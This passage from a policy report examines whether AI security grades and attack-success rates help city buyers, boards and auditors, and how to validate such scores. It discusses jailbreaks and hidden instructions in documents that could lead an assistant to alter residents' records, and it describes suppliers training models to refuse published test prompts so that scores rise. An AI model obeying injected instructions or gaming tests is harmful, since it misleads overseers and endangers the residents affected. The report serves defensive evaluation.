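### The case for a single grade

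Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) introduced the five grades for the original safety benchmark in *AILUMINATE* and argued that they give non-experts something they can act on. They expected experts to also look at the results for each hazard, since a system that suits one use may be unsuitable for another.

This design has several advantages. A buyer who receives a profile still has to choose one product, and will combine the results somehow, perhaps by giving most weight to the measure that is easiest to understand. A published rule at least applies the same weights to every supplier, and outsiders can criticise it. It also stops suppliers from advertising whichever figure makes their own product look best, as they can when one reports successes per attempt and another reports successes per scenario. And five broad grades imply less precision than a score of 91.5.

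Grading against a reference system does have advantages. Nobody has established what failure rate is acceptable for a general chatbot, and a fixed limit could soon become too easy to meet or remain out of reach. If MLCommons replaces the reference as systems improve, a grade of "Good" will require better performance each time. Goel and colleagues add that without independent measurement, the most secure suppliers gain little from improving their defences, because they cannot show buyers the difference.

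These arguments are strongest for a first selection among many products for the same low-risk job, where a mistake does little harm and somebody will look at the details later. They depend on those details being available. In version 1.0, Maple and colleagues withhold each system's results by hazard and by type of attack because they can't yet give reliable margins of error. This is responsible, but it removes the detailed results that Ghosh and colleagues relied on. A city worried about privacy can see that the eight systems together failed on 17.7% of ordinary privacy prompts and 20.6% under attack, but not which system did best.

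Two changes to the grades would preserve more of the information decision makers need. The first is to deny an overall "Good" to any system whose result for any important hazard or attack exceeds a stated limit. With a limit of 20%, the uneven chatbot would lose its advantage over the even one. The limit should allow for sampling error, or systems that face more tests would again be at a disadvantage. The second is to print the failure rate beside the grade, as in "Good: 29% of test prompts produced a harmful response". Procurers could still compare grades, and a board assessing a single product could compare the failure rate with its own limit.

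## How non-technical readers understand and use scores

Printing a failure rate beside a grade gives procurers and board members more to work with, but they still have to understand it and act on it sensibly. The fifth premise is that readers decide better with a score than without one. A usable score would pass three tests:

- *Comprehension:* readers can explain what the score means and what it leaves out.
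- *Choice:* readers pick the better product, or turn down an unfit one, more often with the score than without it.
- *Reliance:* readers then rely on the system neither too much nor too little.

A score can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose a council member sees that Supplier A's assistant is graded "Fair" and Supplier B's "Good", and picks B. That is probably the right choice, because A's assistant can change residents' records. But the council member may not know that the grades came from attack tests, and may take "Good" to mean that nobody needs to check B's answers.

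### Labels that raise trust

Most of the closest experiments measure whether a label makes people trust an AI system more, which is not one of the three tests. Suppose two assistants deserve trust of 80 and 20 on a scale of 100, and buyers start at 50 for both, which is 30 points too low for the good product and 30 too high for the bad one. A label that adds 9 points to both cuts the error to 21 points for the good product but raises it to 39 for the bad one, so trust rises while the average error stays at 30. A helpful label would have to raise trust in the good product and lower it in the bad one, and researchers can check this only if they know which product is better. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, point out that researchers often use general trust ratings to judge whether people trust a system the right amount, without comparing those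 ratings with the system's actual performance.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) studied a real Swiss label in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. A company can display the label after an audit against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The researchers interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 more, chosen to match the Swiss population by age and sex. Each survey participant picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning. Participants rated their trust in both from 0 to 100, read about the label, then rated the same systems again as if those systems had earned it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones.

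The survey had no comparison group that gave a second rating without the label, so some of the increase may reflect what participants thought the researchers expected. The systems were also imaginary, so nobody could be right or wrong to trust them, and the results don't show how people choose or rely on real systems.

In the interviews, 11 of the 12 participants indicated that the label's definition of security matched what they had in mind, but only two did for "fair user interaction". The apparent agreement on security may still not help a buyer who is worried about attacks on AI. For example, one of the label's security requirements is that companies encrypt data in transit, which does not stop prompt injection. Some participants noticed a similar gap, the lack of accuracy figures, and warned that it could lead to "blind trust".

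*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants wanted verification of an AI system more than any other kind of assurance, but understood verification seals least. Seals generally had no effect on trust, although people who trusted the organisation behind the seal did trust the system more. An interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) likewise thought a label would seem more trustworthy with "a university stamp on it". A respected issuer could therefore make a weak test persuasive.

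Labels with several levels can lower trust as well as raise it. In an experiment reported in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 people saw fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with either no label or a traffic-light label for low, medium or high trustworthiness. Higher levels increased people's trust in the product, their intention to use it and the price they thought it was worth. An earlier experiment by Pfeuffer, with 102 participants, tested labels for the data security and privacy of such devices and found the same pattern for trust and price.

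In both experiments, people rated unlabelled products about the same as products with the middle level. If procurers behave similarly, a supplier with poor security could do better by staying out of a voluntary scheme than by displaying a low grade. The same traffic-light graphic stood for data security and privacy in one experiment and for seven broad criteria in the other. Because the results were similar, it is unclear whether people understood what the label claimed or just reacted to its colour.

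Labels may also affect how people respond when a system fails. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, when a system proved unreliable, people lost trust more sharply if it was certified, because they had expected more of it. Losing trust in an unreliable system is sensible, but a city would prefer its staff to have accurate expectations before the failure.

### Benchmark users and city buyers

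People who work with AI scores professionally are more cautious. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Most were researchers or engineers, and the others included a nurse and a venture capitalist. All of them used scores to compare models, but those in product development and policy seldom considered a score sufficient for a major decision. One software developer reported having "never seen someone launch or not launch" a product because of a benchmark.

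Decision makers were more likely to reject a model for a low score than to approve one for a high score. This is also a sensible way to read attack tests, which can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it is safe. One engineer compared a benchmark to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but little help in judging which of two people is healthier.

Most of Hardy and colleagues' participants could look at the test questions or build a better test. City staff often can't do either. The privacy specialist interviewed for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* didn't know how to judge the figures that suppliers gave her department.

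In two other cases from those interviews, what a supplier disclosed or withheld did change a city's decision. A drone supplier disclosed the conditions in which its product was inaccurate, and the city wrote its usage policy to avoid them. In another city, a supplier refused to give basic information about its model's performance, calling it "proprietary". The city's policy classed that as an unacceptable answer, and the IT director cancelled the purchase. Neither case involved a score. Staff in the first city could recognise the conditions the supplier described, and the second city already had a rule that determined its response.

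Interviews like these can show how people say they make decisions, but not whether a score would improve those decisions. Testing that would take an experiment in which some people see a score, others don't, and the researchers know which choice is better.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 on how officials, board members or auditors read AI security scores. The nearest study is a small survey by Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. Their website grades AI models from F to A+ on four kinds of risk, such as help with cyberattacks. Users can switch between average and worst-case results and trace each grade to the tests behind it.

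Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the website and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 indicated that they agreed:

| Statement about | Volunteers who agreed (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Knowing what the score represents | 20 |
| Being able to find the sources, method and limitations | 15 |
| Understanding how average or worst-case scoring affects rankings | 14 |
| Knowing whether a total score is enough to call a company safe | 12 |
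| Knowing what the score does not represent | 10 |

The gap between 20 and 10 matters because a reader can know that a grade summarises safety tests without realising that the tests did not cover the system's ability to change records. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the volunteers rated their own understanding and never had to explain a score. They also didn't buy or approve a system, so the survey provides evidence on only part of the comprehension test. The 21 volunteers were a convenience sample and can't represent council members or auditors.

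Ghosh and colleagues, who designed AILuminate's grades, say that users might not read the disclaimers or might misunderstand how the scores are displayed. Their proposed remedies include testing the presentation with the intended users and limiting the audience to sophisticated readers. Limiting the audience would exclude many of the non-experts for whom the grades are meant.

### Four ways to present 4%

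Much of the difficulty depends on how a result is presented. Supplier A reports an attack success rate of 4% with one attempt per goal. If its testers used 100 goals, it could present the same result in four ways:

| Format | Supplier A's result | What a reader can correctly infer | What a reader might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | "Very Good" | The measured rate was in a low band | The product is safe enough to use |
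| Percentage | 4% | A small share of something succeeded | Only 4% of attackers will succeed |
| Natural frequency | Testers tried 100 goals once each, and the judge counted 4 as achieved | What the testers did and what they counted | Real attackers would also stop after one attempt |
| Range | 1% to 10% with one attempt per goal | A test of 100 goals leaves a lot of uncertainty | The true danger must lie within the range |

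The grade in the table uses the cut-offs from AILuminate version 0.5. Those cut-offs would also rate Supplier B's 9% as "Good", so a council member would see Supplier A graded one level above B, with no way of knowing that B's testers had ten attempts at each goal. Grades also depend on the formula used to calculate them. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) scored AI agents with two formulas. The rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas gave the same label, out of five including "Moderate", "Elevated" and "High", only 46% of the time. If a board required approval for anything "High", a change of formula could therefore change its decision about the same agents.

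A percentage is more exact than a grade but leaves out what it is a percentage of. Anthropic's coding test, for example, produced two percentages, 0.56% of attempts and 33% of scenarios.

A *natural frequency* avoids this by counting actual cases, such as 4 out of 100 goals. It helps most when a problem involves several percentages at once. In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that people solve such problems correctly much more often when they see counts. In the earlier example, A's judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 3% of failed attacks. Few council members could work out from these percentages how many of the reported successes are real. In counts, the answer is easier to see:

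- Out of 1,000 goals, attackers really achieve about 11.
- The judge recognises about 10 of those 11.
- It also wrongly flags about 30 of the other 989.
- It therefore reports about 40 successes, of which only 10 are real.

In experiments on news and statistics that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, giving a numerical range reduced people's trust in a figure only slightly. That loss of trust is the main worry about ranges, but a bigger problem for A is that different ranges measure different things. The range of 1% to 10% covers only the chance involved in which goals the testers picked. Over ten attempts, A's rate could be anywhere from 4% to 34%, even if the 4% were exact. A reader who saw only the first range would probably underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

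No single format covers everything a council member needs, but a few plain sentences could:

> Testers tried 100 goals once each, and the judge counted 4 as achieved. With ten attempts at each goal, the count could be between 4 and 34, or higher if attackers learn from their failures. A successful attacker could change residents' records.

This takes longer to read than "Very Good", and nobody has tested whether council members would make better decisions with it. But it includes the number of attempts and the possible harm, which the grade leaves out.

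### Comparisons, thresholds and evidence

Different readers need different information about a score. A procurer needs to see products compared under the same conditions, with a warning when the difference is too small to matter. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that the rankings of mid-ranked models were unstable, and that the method of scoring responses affected the results more than the choice of prompts did. A procurer should therefore give little weight to small differences between mid-ranked products, and ask whether the same judge scored all of them.

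The procurer may also need to see more than one number. On Emmerson and colleagues' website, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both have an average safety score of about 72 out of 100. Scoring each test question by the model's worst response to any version of it lowers the scores to 50 for Gemma and 36 for Llama. A procurer who saw only the averages would consider the models about equally safe, but one who also saw the worst-case scores and expected attackers to keep rewording their requests would choose Gemma.

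A ranking is less useful to a governance board than a threshold tied to a consequence. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports on interviews with people who develop safety benchmarks. One of them said that good and bad scores have no clear consequences, except that a company with a good score can say "my product is okay". Another worried that benchmarks could give developers "a false sense" of safety.

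The city's board could set its own rule before it sees any results. For example, if attackers achieve more than 2 of 100 record-changing goals within ten attempts each, Supplier A's assistant loses its permission to change records until it passes a new test. Council members can debate this rule without knowing how a jailbreak works, because it concerns how much risk to accept and what to do when the limit is exceeded. The board would need specialist advice on how many goals to test.

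Someone also needs the authority to enforce the rule. The IT director who cancelled a purchase worked in a city whose policy made the AI review a required step. A better score would have changed little in some other cities, where the staff who ran such reviews couldn't influence the final decision and many purchases went ahead even though the suppliers had fallen short.

An auditor needs to trace the score to its evidence, including the prompts, the responses, the judge's verdicts and the version of the product. For Supplier A, the quickest check would be to read the four responses that the judge counted as successes. With the error rates in the example above, about three of the four would be false alarms. The auditor should also read a sample of the 96 responses counted as failures, in case the judge missed some successes. Emmerson and colleagues publish their code, data and results, so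 an auditor can make this kind of check, which is impossible if a supplier publishes only a grade.

A single document could serve all three readers if it began with the comparison and the threshold and linked each to the underlying records. Those records matter even to readers who never open them, because they depend on the auditor to check the figures.

### Rough scores and supplier assurances

Many cities have no such document, and without a crude score they often have only the supplier's word. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested whether incomplete information is better than none. They recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or whether a picture showed skin cancer. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it over to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct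 answers.

The good systems were right 90% of the time and the poor ones only 15%. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy score for each. The score was deliberately incomplete. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the poor ones, which stood for products that do well in tests and badly in use. From these settings one can calculate how often a randomly chosen system would be right:

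| Poor systems (of ten) | Chosen without scores | Chosen from those with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. With six poor systems, the score therefore makes AI worth using when it otherwise would not be. With nine, even the systems with high scores do worse than the person would alone, so it is usually best to use none of them.

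Participants used the scores well to choose between systems. They avoided most of the poor systems, and their results improved considerably when three or six of the ten were poor, but less when nine were. The scores didn't change how often participants handed decisions over to a system. By the tests above, the scores helped people decide which system to use, but not whether to use one at all.

Showing people exactly which system was good did not solve the reliance problem. A further group of 30 people, who had this information and faced nine poor systems, almost always avoided the poor ones, but they handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Their excessive caution cost them about 20% of what they could have earned.

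This is the best evidence that a rough score can be better than none, and it supports using one to make a shortlist. It gives weaker support for using one when a board has to approve or reject a single system. The study's conditions were also easier than those a city would face. Participants learned after each decision whether it was right, while a city may never discover that an attack succeeded. In the study, a low score always meant a poor system, and no supplier could adjust its product to improve its score.

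The reply also depends on the score tending to favour the better product. A score with random errors can still improve choices on average, but one that consistently favours the wrong kind of product makes them worse. The city's two attack success rates may have this bias because they were measured with different numbers of attempts. A council without scores could still ask each supplier what an attacker could change through its assistant, and for this purchase the answers would probably be a better guide than the two percentages.

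## Validating a score before relying on it

A rough score improves a city's choices only if it tends to favour the better product, both at the time of purchase and afterwards. The sixth premise is that a score stays accurate over time and when suppliers try to score well. Checking this requires knowing what a particular reader will use the score for, because its *validity* can be good for one use and poor for another. A grade might rank chatbots correctly but not help a city decide whether to let one of them change residents' records.

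Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) that evaluators should recheck a measure's validity whenever they use it in a new context, and should demand stronger evidence when the stakes are high. They admit that nobody has a definite rule for how much evidence is enough.

Benchmark papers often provide little evidence that their scores are valid. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks dealt with alignment, the category that includes harmlessness, so the figures for security tests alone could differ.

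### Kinds of evidence

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity evidence. Some of them, adapted to a trust score and combined with two checks of reliability, lead to these tests:

| Kind of evidence | Test for a trust score | Result that would count against the score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between assessors | Two teams score the same product separately | They often give different grades |
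| Stability on repetition | A team retests the same version with new prompts of the same kind | The grade changes although the product has not |
| Coverage of relevant attacks (content validity) | Specialists list the attacks the buyer fears, then look for them in the test | The test omits an important one |
| Agreement with independent measures (convergent validity) | Researchers compare the ranking with one from another method, such as the expert hours needed to break each product | The two rankings barely agree |
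| Prediction of later compromise (predictive validity) | Researchers score many products, then record which ones attackers compromise | Low-scoring products do no worse than high-scoring ones |
| Effect on decisions (consequential validity) | Some readers see the score and others don't, and the researchers know the better choice | Readers with the score choose no better |

Agreement between assessors needs a correction for luck. *Kappa* measures how far they get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

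κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two teams agree on 80% of grades but would agree on 70% by chance, κ is only 0.33. Bean and colleagues had experts use a detailed form to review how benchmarks were built. For the 46 papers reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a similar measure, so even experts with a detailed form disagreed a good deal.

Small tests make grades unstable. Suppose a product's true failure rate is 7%, and "Very Good" allows up to 7.7%, as in AILuminate version 0.5. If each test used 100 new prompts and the judge made no errors, the product would earn "Very Good" in about 60% of tests. Two such tests would give different grades nearly half the time.

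Which attacks a score should cover depends on the buyer. The city should check that the score covers attacks that alter residents' records, including instructions hidden in the web pages and documents the assistant reads. Bean and colleagues found that at least 27% of benchmarks chose some of their material because it was easy to obtain, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Disagreement between two measures is harder to interpret. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) applied four scoring systems to 600 flaws in Microsoft software. Agreement between the systems was close to chance, and only five flaws appeared in all four top-100 lists. Some of the systems rate severity and others the likelihood of attack, so the disagreement doesn't prove any of them wrong. But it would be a serious mistake for a buyer to treat the four scores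 as interchangeable.

A score should also be unrelated to things it isn't meant to measure, which Wallach and colleagues call *discriminant validity*. UK AISI's finding that general ability is a poor guide to resistance is encouraging, because it suggests that a resistance score needn't just reflect general ability. Another simple test is to score a product with its safeguards on and then off. If the score doesn't get worse, either the safeguards do nothing or the score can't detect their effect.

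### What 300 clean trials exclude

Suppose testers attack a product 300 times and never succeed. If each trial has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A run of 300 clean trials excludes only success rates above about 1%. Excluding rates above 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials, and excluding rates above 0.01% takes 30,000.

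Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" doesn't show that a drug is safe, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. In AI tests, thoroughness depends on how many successful attacks the judge recognises. If it recognises only half of them, the bound doubles, and 300 clean trials exclude only rates above about 2%.

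The bound assumes independent trials, but testers often build 300 prompts from a few methods. Suppose they apply ten jailbreaks to 30 requests each, and every jailbreak works on either all of its requests or none. The test then has only ten independent trials, so the exact upper bound is 26%.

Even 300 independent prompts wouldn't simulate an attacker, who searches for prompts that work. If one wording in 10,000 defeats the city's assistant, 300 random wordings will miss it 97% of the time. An attacker who finds it can use it on every attempt until somebody fixes the problem. Attackers also learn from each response, as they did in Nasr and colleagues' retests.

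Testers can partly solve this by counting attackers instead of prompts. If 60 people each spend a day attacking the product, without sharing notes, and all fail, the upper bound on the chance that a similar person would succeed in a day is about 5%. Each person can adapt freely, because the whole day counts as one trial. The bound is only reliable if the testers resemble the real attackers, and lowering it to 1% would take 300 people, all of whom fail.

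### EPSS and observed attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is the best precedent for testing a security score against later events. Every day, it estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each published software flaw within the next 30 days. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) built version 3 from data on 192,035 flaws. They trained the model on data up to October 2022, calculated scores for 1 December, and compared them with the attacks that network sensors recorded over the next 30 days.

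| Rule for choosing flaws to fix | Share of all flaws chosen | Chosen flaws that came under attack | Attacked flaws that the rule caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| CVSS of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |

EPSS identified twice as many of the attacked flaws with about a quarter of the work. Its probabilities were also close to the observed frequencies. Its average squared error, known as the Brier score, was 0.016, where 0 is perfect. Because attacks are rare, giving every flaw the same 4% chance would have scored about 0.040. EPSS did better than that, but by less than a reader might infer from 0.016 alone.

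Much of the test was probably the easy task of recognising flaws that attackers were already using, since nearly 8,000 of the 12,243 flaws that the sensors had recorded in six and a half years came under attack that month. The sensors also counted every attempt, whether or not it succeeded, and couldn't reliably distinguish criminals from researchers. The result therefore supports using EPSS to forecast attempted attacks, but doesn't show that it can forecast harm.

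Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, set a harder test for version 4. They took flaws published between March and December 2025, reconstructed each one's scores 30 days after publication, and removed those already in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Of the remaining 38,368 flaws, 40 entered the catalogue within the next 180 days. An organisation that could examine 5% of the flaws would have caught 16 of the 40 using EPSS, 5 using CVSS, and about 2 by choosing at random.

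For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, the order reversed: EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4. Small numbers could explain this, since 16 out of 40 is consistent with a true share of about 25% to 57%, and 3 out of 11 with 6% to 61%. The CVSS results also depended heavily on how the researchers broke ties. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 flaws selected by CVSS score were tied at 9.8, so the order of publication decided which of the tied flaws were selected. A scale with five grades would also leave procurers with many ties.

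Koscinski and colleagues are more critical. Of 1,226 flaws in the same catalogue, only 19.9% had an EPSS score of 0.5 or more in any monthly snapshot before they were listed, and 22.4% had no earlier score at all. The 0.5 cut-off is strict, since we should expect attackers to exploit some flaws with a 10% forecast. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof of safety. EPSS seems useful for deciding what to fix first, but more than half of the newly exploited flaws in the 2025 test fell outside its list.

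The 2023 paper lists no funder. It acknowledges contributions to the model from organisations including the security companies Fortinet and GreyNoise, and its researchers came from the Cyentia Institute, the RAND Corporation and two universities. Martinuz and Ceravolo work at the University of Milan. Their less favourable results are especially useful because they are based on public archives that anyone can check.

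### Company security ratings and later breaches

Bitsight rates organisations' security from the outside, on a scale much like a credit score. It looks for signs such as infected computers and slow software updates. A rating like this is closer than EPSS to a trust score for a product, because it combines many measures and non-specialists use it.

Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* compared ratings at the start of each year with cyber insurance notifications and claims during that year. The data covered 12,000 organisations and almost 16,000 company-years from 2018 to 2021, with an incident rate of 2.35%. Compared with companies rated 750 or higher, the risk of an incident was:

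- 1.1 times as high for ratings of 700 to 750
- 1.5 times for 650 to 700
- 3.2 times for 500 to 650
- 4.8 times for 300 to 500

The rating therefore put groups of companies in the right order, but it was much less informative about any one company. The best band's incident rate can't have been higher than the 2.35% average, so the worst band's was at most about 11%. That means most companies with very poor ratings had no reported incident that year.

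The overall rating also ranked only fifth among the measures the study tested. Four of its components, led by how quickly a company installs security updates, were more closely related to incidents. Bitsight had given these components too little weight, so the overall rating obscured the most informative data in it. Bitsight could discover this only because someone had outcome data.

The study lists no funder, but it wasn't independent. Bitsight supplied the ratings and publishes the paper on its website, and it had earlier announced a partnership with Marsh McLennan (InsuranceNewsNet, *BitSight and Marsh McLennan collaborate to bolster organizations cybersecurity performance*). Marsh McLennan did not share its claims data with Bitsight, which made it harder for Bitsight to adjust the ratings to fit the claims.

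Choi and Johnson (2021), two university researchers, tested Bitsight's ratings on hospitals, again with ratings that the company supplied. *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* covers 3,528 hospital-years from 2014 to 2019. Past breaches count towards the rating, so Choi and Johnson used only ratings from before each breach to avoid predicting breaches from their own effects. Each extra point was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, which compounds to about 45% lower odds for 100 points.

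The study is weaker on absolute risk. Its summary puts the yearly chance of a breach at poorly rated hospitals at 14% to 33%, while the main text gives 38% to 49%. Both ranges are probably far too high for ordinary hospitals. The researchers started with a national list of about 4,800 hospitals but deliberately included many that had been breached, which made up 257 of the 588 in the sample. Many reported breaches also involved loss, theft or staff errors rather than hacking. A procurer could use these results to support a ranking, but they are not reliable enough for a board to set a limit on risk.

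### Missing outcome data and rare attacks

Nobody can yet repeat these studies for AI products, because much of the necessary data is missing:

| Data needed | Source in the earlier studies | Situation for AI products |
|---|---|---|
| A stable name for what was scored | A public number for every software flaw | A supplier can change the model behind a product without changing its name |
| Attempted attacks | Worldwide sensors, with 6.4 million dated observations | Operators hold conversation logs, but someone has to recognise the attacks |
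| Successful attacks and losses | Insurance claims and compulsory notices of large hospital breaches | Incident databases rely mostly on cases that become public |
| Cases without an attack | Lists of all published flaws, insured companies or hospitals | No full list of systems in use |

The last row is easy to overlook. Researchers can't tell from a list of compromised chatbots alone whether chatbots with good grades are compromised less often. They also need to know how many chatbots with each grade were not compromised.

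Even with better records, serious attacks may be too rare to validate a score. Suppose attackers seriously compromise 1% of well-graded products and 2% of poorly graded ones each year. Researchers would need about 2,300 product-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, they would need about 23,500. A city with two assistants will never collect that much data, and boards should not wait for a catastrophe to find out whether their score was right.

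An insurer or a national purchasing body might be able to validate a score for less extreme losses. If the worst grade carried 4.8 times the risk of the best, as with Bitsight's ratings, and the best grade's rate was 1%, about 300 product-years in each group would be enough. In practice they would need more, because many products share a few underlying models. One new jailbreak could compromise hundreds of products in the same week, and those incidents would be closer to one observation than to hundreds.

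Researchers can also study more common events, such as confirmed cases in which an assistant took an action its user had no right to request. However, a score that predicts one kind of event well may be worse at predicting another. EPSS predicted attempts very well but did much less well at predicting which new flaws would enter the catalogue. Another substitute is to check whether today's score predicts the result of a later adaptive test by a different team. This can be done within weeks and doesn't require anyone to be harmed, but it doesn't show how often criminals will attack.

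The rarity of real incidents is therefore a good reason for a score's makers to limit what they claim. Without evidence from such incidents, they might justify saying that a product "resisted attacks better than these five products", but not that it is "low risk".

### When a score expires

A security score can go out of date within weeks. One flaw that Martinuz and Ceravolo describe had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 by day 30. Its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 over the same period because, under the researchers' rules, a newly available official rating replaced the earlier one. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) recommends storing every EPSS score with its date and model version, since a score without them can mislead readers.

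A scoring method can also lose accuracy over time. *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, which supports the model's development, reports that version 3 became slightly less accurate over two years. The company's later post, *EPSS V5 Is Here*, reports that on the same data from May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.025. The company ran these tests itself and sells support for the model, but it could detect and publish the decline because new attack data arrived every day.

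It is harder to tell how quickly AI grades become outdated, because MLCommons changed too much between its 2025 and 2026 releases for a comparison to isolate the effect of time.

For a deployed AI product, changes to the product may matter more than the age of the score. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but was much easier to attack when it operated a graphical interface. A score from the coding environment should expire when someone connects the model to a graphical interface.

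A change in permissions can change the risk without changing the attack success rate. If the city let Supplier B's assistant edit records, the attack test might still be accurate, but any grade that took harm into account would be wrong. The attack test itself needs repeating when the model or filter changes, or when the assistant is given a new source of outside text.

### Suppliers who aim for the score

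Suppliers can also improve a score without improving the product. A well-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site allowed a few companies to test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several of their own models and found that extra entries could help even when the models were identical.

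The same trick that works on the popularity leaderboard works on security scores and any other score with random error. Suppose a chatbot's true attack success rate is 10%, and its supplier runs ten separate tests of 100 goals each. The lowest result will typically be around 5%. The supplier could truthfully publish only that result, and a buyer who didn't know about the other nine tests would think attacks succeed half as often as they do.

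A supplier can also leave results out. More than half of the AI FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues examined in 2026 contained no performance results. A buyer has no way to tell whether a supplier hid bad results or never ran a test.

A supplier can also get an excellent score by training its model to refuse a published set of prompts, even if similar prompts still work. An assessor can check for this by writing new prompts to the same specification. If 2 of 100 published prompts succeed and 12 of 100 new ones do, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The new prompts might just be harder to refuse, so the assessor should also try both sets on an older model whose training ended before either set existed. If that model does equally well on both, the gap on the new product probably comes from training on the published prompts.

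Keeping test prompts secret helps, but they become less secret each time someone sends them to a supplier's servers. Registration helps limit selective publication because the supplier names the product version and the number of tests in advance, and the assessor publishes every result.

Attackers may respond to scores too. Jacobs and colleagues point out that if defenders ignored flaws with low EPSS scores, attackers might start to favour those flaws. They knew of no evidence that this had happened. Similarly, if a widely used AI grade covered only a few kinds of attack, attackers might switch to the kinds it left out.

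### A validation procedure

Most of this work is too expensive for one city. Whoever publishes a score should pay for the retests and the reader trial, and each buyer should decide what the score is for and when to stop using it. A low-risk purchase may need only the first three steps and the last one. The full procedure, applied to Supplier A's assistant, would be:

1. **Intended use.** The board writes down the decision and the worst mistake it could make. Here it must decide whether the assistant may change residents' records for the next year, and the worst mistake is to approve a product that strangers can easily manipulate. A score that can only rank products fails at this step.

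2. **Threat model.** The city lists likely attackers, their access and their aims. One entry might be a resident with an ordinary account who wants to change somebody else's benefit record and has a week to try. Specialists then compare the list with the attacks in the supplier's test.

3. **Blind retest.** Two independent teams test the version the city will actually use, with new prompts and without knowing the published score. They get access through an ordinary customer account, so that the supplier can't prepare a special version. People check a sample of the judge's decisions, including responses it counted as failed attacks. Before the teams start, the board sets the largest difference between their results that it will accept.

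4. **Adaptive test.** Testers who match the threat model attack the complete product, with its filters and permissions, for a fixed time. The report gives the number of testers, how many succeeded, how long they took and what they could reach. If nobody succeeds, it gives the upper bound for attackers, not for prompts.

5. **Reader trial.** Council members or similar readers choose between products whose weaknesses the researchers already know. Half of them see the score and half see only the usual documents. Some of the choices should include no acceptable product, to find out whether a good-looking grade stops people from rejecting them all. To detect an improvement from 50% to 70% correct choices, the trial would need about 90 readers in each group.

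6. **Follow-up against incidents.** The city logs every change the assistant makes and checks a random sample each month. It reports confirmed attacks, along with the product version, the score and the number of months in use, to a register that it shares with other buyers. It also reports months without an incident. The researchers who analyse the register should note which products received extra protection because of a low score, since successful protection would otherwise make the score look wrong.

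7. **Withdrawal rule.** The board decides in advance what will end its reliance on the score. Suitable triggers include a new model, tool or permission, a published attack that works on the product, a confirmed incident and a fixed expiry date. When one occurs, the assistant loses its permission to change records until it passes a new test.

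## Certificates, minimum standards and assurance cases

Few cities could afford to validate a trust score fully, but they can ask whether a supplier manages its AI properly, whether the product passes a minimum test, whether someone can justify this particular use, and who pays if it goes wrong. Each question requires a different document, and a good answer to one is little evidence for a good answer to the others.

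### Certificates for a management process

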